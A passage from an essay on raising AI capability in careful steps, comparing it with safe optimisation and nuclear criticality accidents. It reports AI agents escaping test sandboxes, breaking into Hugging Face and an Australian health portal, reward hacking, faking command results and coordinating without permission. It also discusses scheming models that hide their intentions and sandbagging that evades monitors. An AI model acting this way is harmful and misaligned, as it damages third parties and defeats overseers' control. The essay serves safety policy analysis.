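In other words, x′ has to be safe even if performance at x is as low as the measurements allow and falls as steeply as possible on the way to x′. The program picks out the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might let it expand the set. It tries the one whose performance is most uncertain, adds the result to its data, and repeats.

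Say h is 0, L is 2, and the lower bound at x = 2 is 6. Performance can't fall to zero in less than 3 units, so every setting up to 5 is safe. If the robot is tested at 5 and the lower bound there is 1, the safe set grows only to 5.5. The steps shrink as the edge gets closer, much as they do for Zsolnay's students.

The guarantee depends on L. If performance could really fall by 4 per unit, then f(5) might have been as low as −6, and the robot could have crashed on a step the program had classified as safe. Engineers can't simply measure L first because, as Fiedler and colleagues note, the measurements would also have to be safe. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 such algorithms, lists this as an open problem.

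The bounds can fail too. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proper bounds, which are often too cautious to allow any exploration, with a simpler rule of thumb. SafeOpt has a mathematical proof of safety, but when they ran it 10,000 times on one test function with a common version of this rule, 2,862 of the runs broke the safety limit.

SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one on the other side. If the danger from AI rises and later falls, as some of Cotton-Barratt's curves allow, this method couldn't reach the second safe range.

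### Testing AI at fixed intervals

These methods depend on the same three conditions. Some measurement has to change before the system reaches the edge, as the neutron count does. The system has to respond to each step much as it did to the last, so that earlier measurements can be used to predict what comes next. And mistakes have to be small enough to survive or undo.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an early attempt to raise AI capability in steps. The company committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. To leave a buffer, it aimed to design tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which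 it would become dangerous.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the buffer is sixfold, so a model that becomes dangerous at 600 units triggers a warning from 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99, sees nothing, and gets the warning at the next test, at 396, which is still a third below the danger point. With a threefold buffer, the model would become dangerous at 300, before the second test.

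The weakness was the figure of six, which, like L in SafeOpt, represented an assumption about how quickly danger can grow between measurements. Nobody had a theory or much data to support it. Effective compute is also hard to define when so much progress comes after pretraining. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at nearly the same log-perplexity, so a developer that judged effective compute by log-perplexity would have had almost no reason, other than the three-month rule, to run new tests between the two.

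Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, keeping the fourfold step but allowing up to six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation between full assessments. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, is built around published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It relies less on a schedule of tests and more on a written judgement about risk, which suits thresholds that Anthropic had found far more ambiguous than it expected. However, the quercetin trial suggests that people bend even numerical rules, and a written judgement is easier to bend.

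### What could play the part of 1/M

Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are the obvious candidates for measuring how close a model is to the edge, since they rise as models improve. But unlike with a neutron counter, nobody knows which reading marks the edge. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, a model that fails such tests is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Failure is reassuring only if the testers did a good job of drawing out what the model can do.

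A count of the mistakes that still keep a model from a harmful result would be closer to 1/M, because it has a natural zero. In the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, 2.3 fewer than with Claude Opus 4.6. If each later model removed another 2.3, the average would reach zero after about two more models. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on two points and model releases aren't equal steps the way units of fuel are. Plans that average one critical failure will also sometimes have none, so the danger starts before the average reaches zero. Still, if a developer published this count for every model, outsiders could extrapolate the trend for at least one hazard.

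The same formula might apply to recursive self-improvement. If people working alone would make progress in AI at a rate H, and AI systems add an amount proportional to the total rate P, then P = H + kP, and M = P/H = 1/(1 − k). So 1/M is the rate of progress without AI's help divided by the actual rate. It is 0.5 if AI doubles the speed of research and 0.1 if AI makes it ten times as fast. A developer could plot 1/M against capability and watch for the line to approach zero.

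H is hard to measure because no leading laboratory does its research without AI for comparison. Developers could estimate it by having some teams work without AI for a while, and even a noisy series of estimates would be more useful than none. The simple formula also leaves out shortages of computing power and the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, either of which could stop a runaway.

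No warning signal helps if the next step can be unlike the last. Small models trained in the same way can differ sharply in ability, and OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest than its predecessor. Nobody can give an L for AI, meaning a limit on how much can change from one step to the next. Developers can make the steps smaller by testing partway through training or giving a model access to new tools one at a time, but they don't know how small the steps need to be.

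A developer can also measure a model's capability too early, like reading the neutron counter too soon, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. If the next model arrives before people have learned what the last one can do, the developer is always working from measurements that are too low.

### Before and after an AI could take over

A developer who gets a step wrong can usually go back to the previous model, unless the new model's weights have been published or the new model can prevent it. The second possibility is the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to gradual approaches in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period in which AI can't kill everyone or resist having its goals changed. "After" is the period in which it could if it tried. They argue that developers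 can do all their testing before, but alignment has to hold after, when developers couldn't recover from even one failure.

They compare this to testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

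Developers could try to deceive an AI into thinking it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AIs that matter would be too smart to fool, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding how it works. Developers could also try to read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do with real power. But that prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds work, and the theory would first be truly tested when failure is fatal.

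Newtonian mechanics is an example of a well-tested theory that breaks down outside the range of its tests. It passed many tests at ordinary speeds, and only small anomalies, such as a slight error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit, suggested that anything was wrong. But anyone who had used it to plan a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, but his *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes nearly the same difficulty and calls it the most fundamental one in shaping what AI systems want. An AI has to reject catastrophic options even though nobody can safely test whether it will. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes."

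The argument holds even if capability rises smoothly. Suppose an AI wants control but will act only when its chance of success is above 90 percent. As models improve, that chance might rise from 50 percent to 70, then to 89 and 91. Behaviour would then go from perfectly obedient to catastrophic in one small step of capability. In SafeOpt's terms, no value of L would have been large enough.

### Tests that are dangerous or uninformative

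*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, argues that AI systems that plan far ahead have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise interfere with the plan. A summary with the same title from CHAI (2024), the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so.

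A test that gives a capable planner a real chance to escape human control is dangerous. If the chance isn't real, the planner may notice and behave well, so the result is uninformative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable planners of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Bengio, who also proposed the Scientist AI, is a co-author.

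A clean test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would rarely reveal itself. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would seize control if it could. If such a model would reveal this in half of all tests, one clean test lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If it would reveal this in only one test in a hundred, the chance after a clean test is still 9.9 percent. Evaluation awareness makes a dangerous model less likely to reveal itself, which moves the developer closer to the second case.

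The dilemma is a strong argument about systems that could take over and would recognise a staged test, but a weaker one about less capable systems. The AI Security Institute's runs with open internet access were risky but informative, and no catastrophe followed because the agents weren't capable enough to cause one. As models improve, tests like these become more dangerous and staged tests become less informative, so the scope for useful testing shrinks gradually. Cohen and colleagues' proposal also needs a way to decide which planners are "sufficiently capable", and developers would have to approach that limit from the safe side, as they would any other.

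### Whether weaker systems give the warning

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects Yudkowsky's other claim, that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and thinks Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as one.

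Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the gradualist case at more length in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. In cybersecurity, for example, AI might match a top expert, later a top hacking team, and later still the best national agencies. The last stage could arrive without warning only if every earlier model with bad intentions had hidden them perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely. He thinks people are more likely to get many warnings and explain them away than to get none.

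Barak also expects defenders to have AI, so a society facing a dangerous model would be stronger than today's. As with Carlsmith's sweet spot, this works only if defenders have enough time between steps to use their AI.

Some evidence supports him. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them on this kept them aligned for longer. It also turned failures seen in real use into tests, and found that models that did better on those tests behaved more safely afterwards. This is how gradualists say progress should go. But forgetting an instruction doesn't involve concealment, so we can learn little from this result about models that hide things.

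A commenter on Barak's post describes a case in which gradual progress would not help. Suppose scheming models can reliably hide at a capability level far below the one at which they could take over. Developers can then study scheming only in models too weak to hide it reliably, but their methods have to work all the way up to the takeover level. These weaker models may also be a poor guide to the ones that hide successfully.

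A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten generations of models with bad intentions come before one that could take over, and each has a 20 percent chance of showing its intentions in a way people notice. The chance of at least one warning is then 89 percent. If all but the first two generations are above X, that chance falls to 36 percent.

Nobody knows where X and Y are. GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing, at least when told to, which suggests X may not be far off for some kinds of concealment. However, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests in ways METR could see. A model might also act early, despite a poor chance of success, if it expected a later model with different goals to replace it. The commenter who raised this possibility thought it could produce a warning, but still thought an AI confident of winning would be in a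 substantially different situation.

Another commenter questioned whether methods usually fail in new situations, since a machine built in America generally works in Australia. That is a fair reply to the Newtonian example, because both analogies depend on an assumption about how different "after" will be. Unlike the machine, though, an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave differently in the new situation.

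Raising capability in steps therefore seems much more promising for preventing misuse by people than for preventing takeover by the model itself. In the case of misuse, the model's abilities grow through levels that testers can measure, and the model has no obvious motive to hide them from its developer. In the case of takeover, the method depends on X being close to Y, or on some way of detecting intentions that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour.

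A third commenter proposed that before each advance of the frontier, current models should almost never fail in the ways that people already test for, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. Somebody replied that a falling failure rate can feel like progress when it isn't, and a developer can certainly lower a measured rate by training the model to pass the tests. Meeting this condition wouldn't prove that the next step was safe, but requiring it would at least stop developers from advancing while known failures were common. The AI Security Institute's runs suggest that the models of 2026 would not meet it.

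## Learning from incidents

Developers who raise capability in steps will get some steps wrong, and their mistakes can help locate the upper edge of the safe operating band. The edge lies somewhere above the point where a system runs without trouble and below the point where it has a serious accident. After a near miss, in which some safeguards fail and another holds, people can estimate how much margin was left. But they can learn these things only if they know what state the system was in and survive to investigate.

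### Sixty accidents with a known edge

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) describes 60 accidents in which a chain reaction started or grew unintentionally. Twenty-two happened in plants that process uranium or plutonium, and the rest in experiments and research reactors. The review leaves out large power reactors.

In a processing plant, the safe range lies entirely below k = 1, because the work never requires a chain reaction. Most of the accidents in these plants involved liquids. A uranium solution loses fewer neutrons in a wide tank than through the sides of a tall, narrow vessel, so k is higher for the same amount of uranium. At Tokaimura in Japan in September 1999, three workers making reactor fuel saved time by pouring the solution from buckets into a wide tank instead of a narrow vessel. The limit for the tank was 2.4 kilograms of uranium.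 They had put in about 16 when a chain reaction started, and two of them died from the radiation.

In all these cases, people crossed an edge that physicists already understood. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists causes such as "too rapid assembly" and "improper procedures". In 1955 the core of an experimental reactor in Idaho melted because of an "incorrect scram" (emergency shutdown), in which an operator lowered the slow control rods when he should have released the fast ones.

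At SL-1, a small army reactor also in Idaho, the design made a single mistake fatal. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the control rods while the reactor was shut down. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, and one of them lifted it about twenty. That rod alone could take the reactor past prompt criticality, the point at which the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons. The power surge killed all three men. Nobody has established why he lifted the rod so far. The same mistake would have been harmless in Fermi's pile, which was too small to reach prompt criticality.

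The reactor's design, the procedures and the pressure to finish a delayed test all contributed to the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986. Power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, so the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. In this type of reactor, k rose as the cooling water turned to steam. Inserting the rods also briefly raised k in part of the core, because the rods had graphite sections. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the fallout spread across Europe.

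Engineers had seen the effect of those graphite sections in 1983, during start-up tests at a similar reactor in Lithuania. They learned from that near miss what was wrong, but the designers didn't change the rods in time, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about the danger. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, but in 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more of the blame on the design.

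Criticality accidents became rare. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last one in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It attributes the decline to safety standards, sturdier designs, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons, among other things. Owners also had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because one after the mid-1970s usually meant a very long shutdown, and some plants never reopened.

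This took decades, and it worked because most of the accidents were small. *Criticality Accidents*, an account of the early American record, counts 25 accidents but only six deaths, three of them in reactor work. Nine of the 25 happened behind heavy shielding. After an accident, investigators could calculate what k had been and why, and the edge stayed in the same place for later crews.

### Why a record without disaster proves little

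If a disaster would kill everyone, nobody will ever look back on a record that contains one. Suppose that a technology is either fairly safe, with a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, or dangerous, with a 10 percent chance. People would still be alive after 20 years in 98 percent of the safe cases and 12 percent of the dangerous ones. An observer on another planet who began with even odds and saw no disaster in that time could conclude that there was an 89 percent chance the technology was the safe kind. But the people who use it would see a clean record in either case, because they can only look at the record if they have survived.

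Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may draw the same conclusion as the distant observer. Some say they may, because they were less likely to survive if the technology was dangerous. (A prisoner who lives through a firing squad may reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.) Others say that an observation counts as evidence only if the observer could have seen something else. Even if survivors can learn from their own survival, they learn only about the technology they have been using. They would learn little about a much stronger AI system from twenty safe years with weak ones.

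Near misses are more informative than disasters because people survive them however high the risk is. Suppose that all but one of a system's safeguards have failed on ten occasions, and the last one has held each time. Even if that last safeguard fails one time in ten, it has a 35 percent chance of holding all ten times. A count of disasters would then be zero, and only the near misses would show how much had depended on one safeguard.

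Clean records also have a more ordinary problem, in that they leave out whatever nobody noticed. This mattered a great deal for AI in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

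According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through a shared service they used to install software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

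METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why so many agents took part. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible, because the flaw they had to use couldn't be exploited. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

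Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined in, though a few refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns in the models' behaviour as causes of the incident. The agents sought credit without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), kept going when a task was impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. Training had encouraged some of this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly often probed their surroundings beyond the limits of the task, and OpenAI found cases in which this earned a reward. The company also blames itself for running the test without the safeguards that its customers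 get.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software service. It blocked the routes it had identified and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. As with the rods at Chernobyl, the people who could have acted on the problem weren't the ones who had seen it.

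METR also found that agents had faked the results of commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Whichever account is right, investigators of an AI incident have a problem that reactor engineers don't, because the system they are investigating may try to falsify the evidence.

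### Three more incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

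Anthropic said the cause was a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet. Each model reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on, while the research model stopped. Mythos 5 first reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

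OpenAI found another case in its own records. On 18 June, an agent in an internal test was looking up public spending on medicines in Australia when a government website blocked its access to some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got around the restriction, entered the system behind the Medicare statistics portal, and wrote files to an internal server. The incident may also have affected three other agencies. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished statistics and internal file names but no personal data. OpenAI has explained only that its models took actions it didn't intend while trying to look up answers.

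OpenAI had been tightening its test environments since July, but in September one of its internal models again gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard gives no cause beyond the model bypassing security safeguards, and mentions no damage. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models.

In the three earlier cases, the developer found out late:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | What led to the discovery |
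|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three organisations | from April | 24 July | a review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | a search for misaligned behaviour |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | a security alert, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in |

Most of the victims hadn't noticed either. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached didn't know about the break-ins. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. A count of known incidents at the end of June would have included none of these, although the Medicare break-in and at least one of Anthropic's had already happened.

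Fermi's safety rods could drop in about two seconds, while his reaction took a minute or more to double. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect the attack to its own test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That response would be fast enough for an attack like this one if the alert goes off and somebody acts on it.

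### Faulty set-up or too much capability

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. He told the Science Media Centre that the phrase "going rogue" wrongly suggests a system with its own motive. If they are right, developers can prevent such incidents by sealing their test environments, describing them truthfully to the models and removing impossible tasks.

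There is good evidence for this. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It later found that running the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made these measurements afterwards, when it knew what to look for. In June, it had received an alert and let the test continue.

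A hundredfold reduction might also help less than it seems to, because one agent can start something that hundreds join. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 2,000 chance of starting an attack. About ten will. If each agent's chance is a hundred times lower, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one starts an attack, and over ten such tests that rises to 63 percent. The attack would probably be smaller, though, since the other agents would also be less inclined to join.

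The case for blaming the set-up is strongest for Anthropic, whose models used a route that was already open. It is weaker for OpenAI, which had tested its isolated environment. Its agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI blocked one route, the agents found another within days. The Medicare agent wasn't even taking a hacking test. The September escape came after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its defences, although this time there was no reported harm.

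An incident can be due to both a faulty set-up and the system's capability. The man who lifted the rod at SL-1 made a mistake, but it was fatal because of what that reactor could do. A model from 2023 in the same badly sealed test would probably have failed its task and stopped. If a mistake that used to be harmless now leads to a break-in, the safety margin has shrunk, even if human error contributed to every incident.

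OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and takes it to show that capable agents can get around technical controls when they lack proper safeguards. That condition matters because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched many safeguards off. The incidents therefore show that capability had passed what OpenAI's test environment could contain, but not that it had passed what all of today's safeguards together could contain.

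Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than the one involved, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this, so it is best read as an informed guess. Others may find the limited damage reassuring. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

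Amodei's basic point is sound, because the amount of damage depended on the agents' aim. That aim was to learn how a test was scored, and they did a great deal to achieve it. Small losses are therefore weak evidence of how much harm the same agents could have done with a different aim. What stopped them also matters. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine, and that this removed all the coordinators it had identified. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI's detection played no part in ending the attack on Hugging Face.

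### Evidence that would settle it

Developers could rebuild the faulty tests inside a sealed copy of the internet and run older and newer models through them, with the usual safeguards on and off. If old and new models break out equally often, and the safeguards stop nearly all breakouts, the set-up was the main cause. If only the newer models break out, and some do so with every safeguard on, the models have become too capable for the safeguards to contain. However, the models might recognise the copy as a test, and models can also mistake the real internet for a copy, as Mythos 5 did.

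The trend in escapes after the repairs will also be informative. Criticality accidents became rare as operation improved, and staying below k = 1 was no harder in 1990 than in 1950. AI developers, by contrast, have to improve their operation faster than their models improve at getting around it. To see whether they are succeeding, outsiders need the number of runs as well as the number of escapes. Anthropic's six escapes in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. The AI Security Institute's figure was ten in 122, but with the internet deliberately left open, so such rates are comparable only between similar tests.

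How reassuring the limited harm is depends on what the agents would have been willing to do. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this question, along with whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. The agents' messages give mixed evidence. When one agent proposed writing to the real owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to without explicit consent. But hundreds had already joined an attack that many of them described as outside their task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry should also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address it. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

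In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. These agents discussed their plans in reasoning that people could read, and for the most part they tried to deceive only a scoring program. If later agents learn to hide their plans from people too, a year without incidents could mean that the repairs worked or that nobody can see the failures. Developers could tell which is true by planting staged break-ins in their own records and counting how many their monitors find.

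## Setting a limit, a margin and the conditions for raising it

Theory, tests and incidents can give an estimate of where the upper edge lies, but the estimate will be wrong by some amount. To turn it into a rule, somebody has to decide how far below the estimated edge to set the operating limit, and write down what evidence would justify moving it. Without those written conditions, the limit may stay in force long after it has stopped making sense, or be abandoned the first time it costs somebody money.

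### How large the margin has to be

Part of the margin covers error in the estimate. The rest covers growth, because AI systems keep improving between the moment one reaches the limit and the moment people have noticed and stopped. If a capability doubles every D months, and detection and response together take R months, it grows in that time by a factor of

2^(R/D)

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. If detection and response take two months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, in the meantime. If the edge of the safe band is at 100-hour tasks, the limit can't be higher than about 71 hours, even if the tests are perfect.

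Doubling times differ by field. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. The last row below is a hypothetical case in which AI has sped up its own development.

| Doubling time | Response in two weeks | Response in two months | Response in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
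| 5 months | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.08 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |

Two months may be too low an estimate for the response. OpenAI took 54 days just to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find the earliest break-in by its own agents.

Measurement error increases the margin further. METR's standard reading for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the top of the range was 40 hours, 3.5 times as high. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 gives a margin of about 5, so if the edge is at 100 hours, developers should stop when the measured value reaches 20 hours. If weak elicitation might hide another factor of two, the margin is 10 and the limit is 10 hours. That is a little too cautious if the two errors are independent, since both are unlikely to be at their worst together. The usual rule for combining independent errors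 gives a margin of 6 and a limit of about 17 hours.

Capability also rises in jumps from one model to the next. A developer whose current model scores 15 hours is under a 20-hour limit, but if its next model doubles that score, the developer will have built a 30-hour model before anyone can test it. The rule therefore has to apply to a forecast of the next model's score, made before training starts, as well as to the current model's score.

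A margin that was big enough last year may be too small now if models are improving faster. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That corresponds to a k of about 0.5 in the simple formula for recursive self-improvement given earlier. The pace can also change for other reasons. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and spending on computers, and less to automation.

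Official guidance calls for margins but doesn't specify their size. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to allow for improvements after a test, weak elicitation, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gives similar advice. To set a number, a regulator could start by asking each developer for its response time, which the developer could measure with unannounced drills.

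### Caps on computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping AI systems at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and post-training of an existing model at 10²³. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations, which is nearly ten times MIRI's training cap but about a hundredth of Aguirre's.

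The thousandfold difference between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's reflects how much each trusts estimates of where the safe band ends. Aguirre wants to keep today's kind of AI tools and stop short of superintelligence. MIRI thinks nobody knows where the band ends, so it sets its cap below models that people already use, effectively treating the whole frontier as part of the safety margin.

Both caps are clear, and inspectors can check them by counting chips, but a fixed cap allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start. This may already have weakened MIRI's cap, since the treaty would permit Magic's smaller run, under monitoring, but forbid DeepSeek V4 Pro, which by Magic's figures is about as good at predicting text.

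MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into better algorithms. That would help if it worked, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre. Aguirre would let an agency lower the cap instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators could easily keep such rules up to date. They also point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and get a growing share of their ability from the computing used to run them.

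Aguirre's second cap partly addresses that last point, but it is loose. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 10¹¹ operations per token, so a cap of 10²⁰ operations a second would allow ten million copies to run at once, each writing 100 tokens a second.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI companies, much as financial regulators supervise whole firms whose products change quickly. This settles who is covered, but a covered company would still need to know when to stop.

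### Limits held until people can monitor the models

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first common limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. As log-perplexity falls towards 0.68 to 0.70, he expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to recognise tests more often, so the limit would hold developers back while their existing tools are failing.

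Pachocki doesn't say where the limit should be. To come before the window in which he expects new transformative abilities, it has to be above 0.70 by some margin. A developer held at 0.72 could still make its models much more capable through post-training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so much depends on the "other measurements", which he doesn't specify.

The milestone needs a number too. Developers might plant 300 cases of sabotage in their records and require a new monitor to catch every one. By the rule of three, this would put its miss rate below 1 percent. But the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage that people had thought to plant, and a model that hides its intentions may find others. Even so, Pachocki's proposal is better designed than most because it identifies the missing safeguard and gives developers a reason to create it.

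On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in a post on the company's website. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

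*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it, and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The post also recommends perplexity as the main measure, which fits badly with a limit relative to people. Nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's code how far a model is beyond a good programmer, let alone a good diplomat.

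The proposal may also be circular. If the limit rises with human abilities, and those include what people can do with AI's help, then each better model makes people more capable and so helps to justify the next. Altman and Brockman could avoid this by counting only what people can do and check unaided, but the limit would then hardly ever rise.

### Thresholds set by an agency

On the same day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The other two are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a set of capability thresholds.

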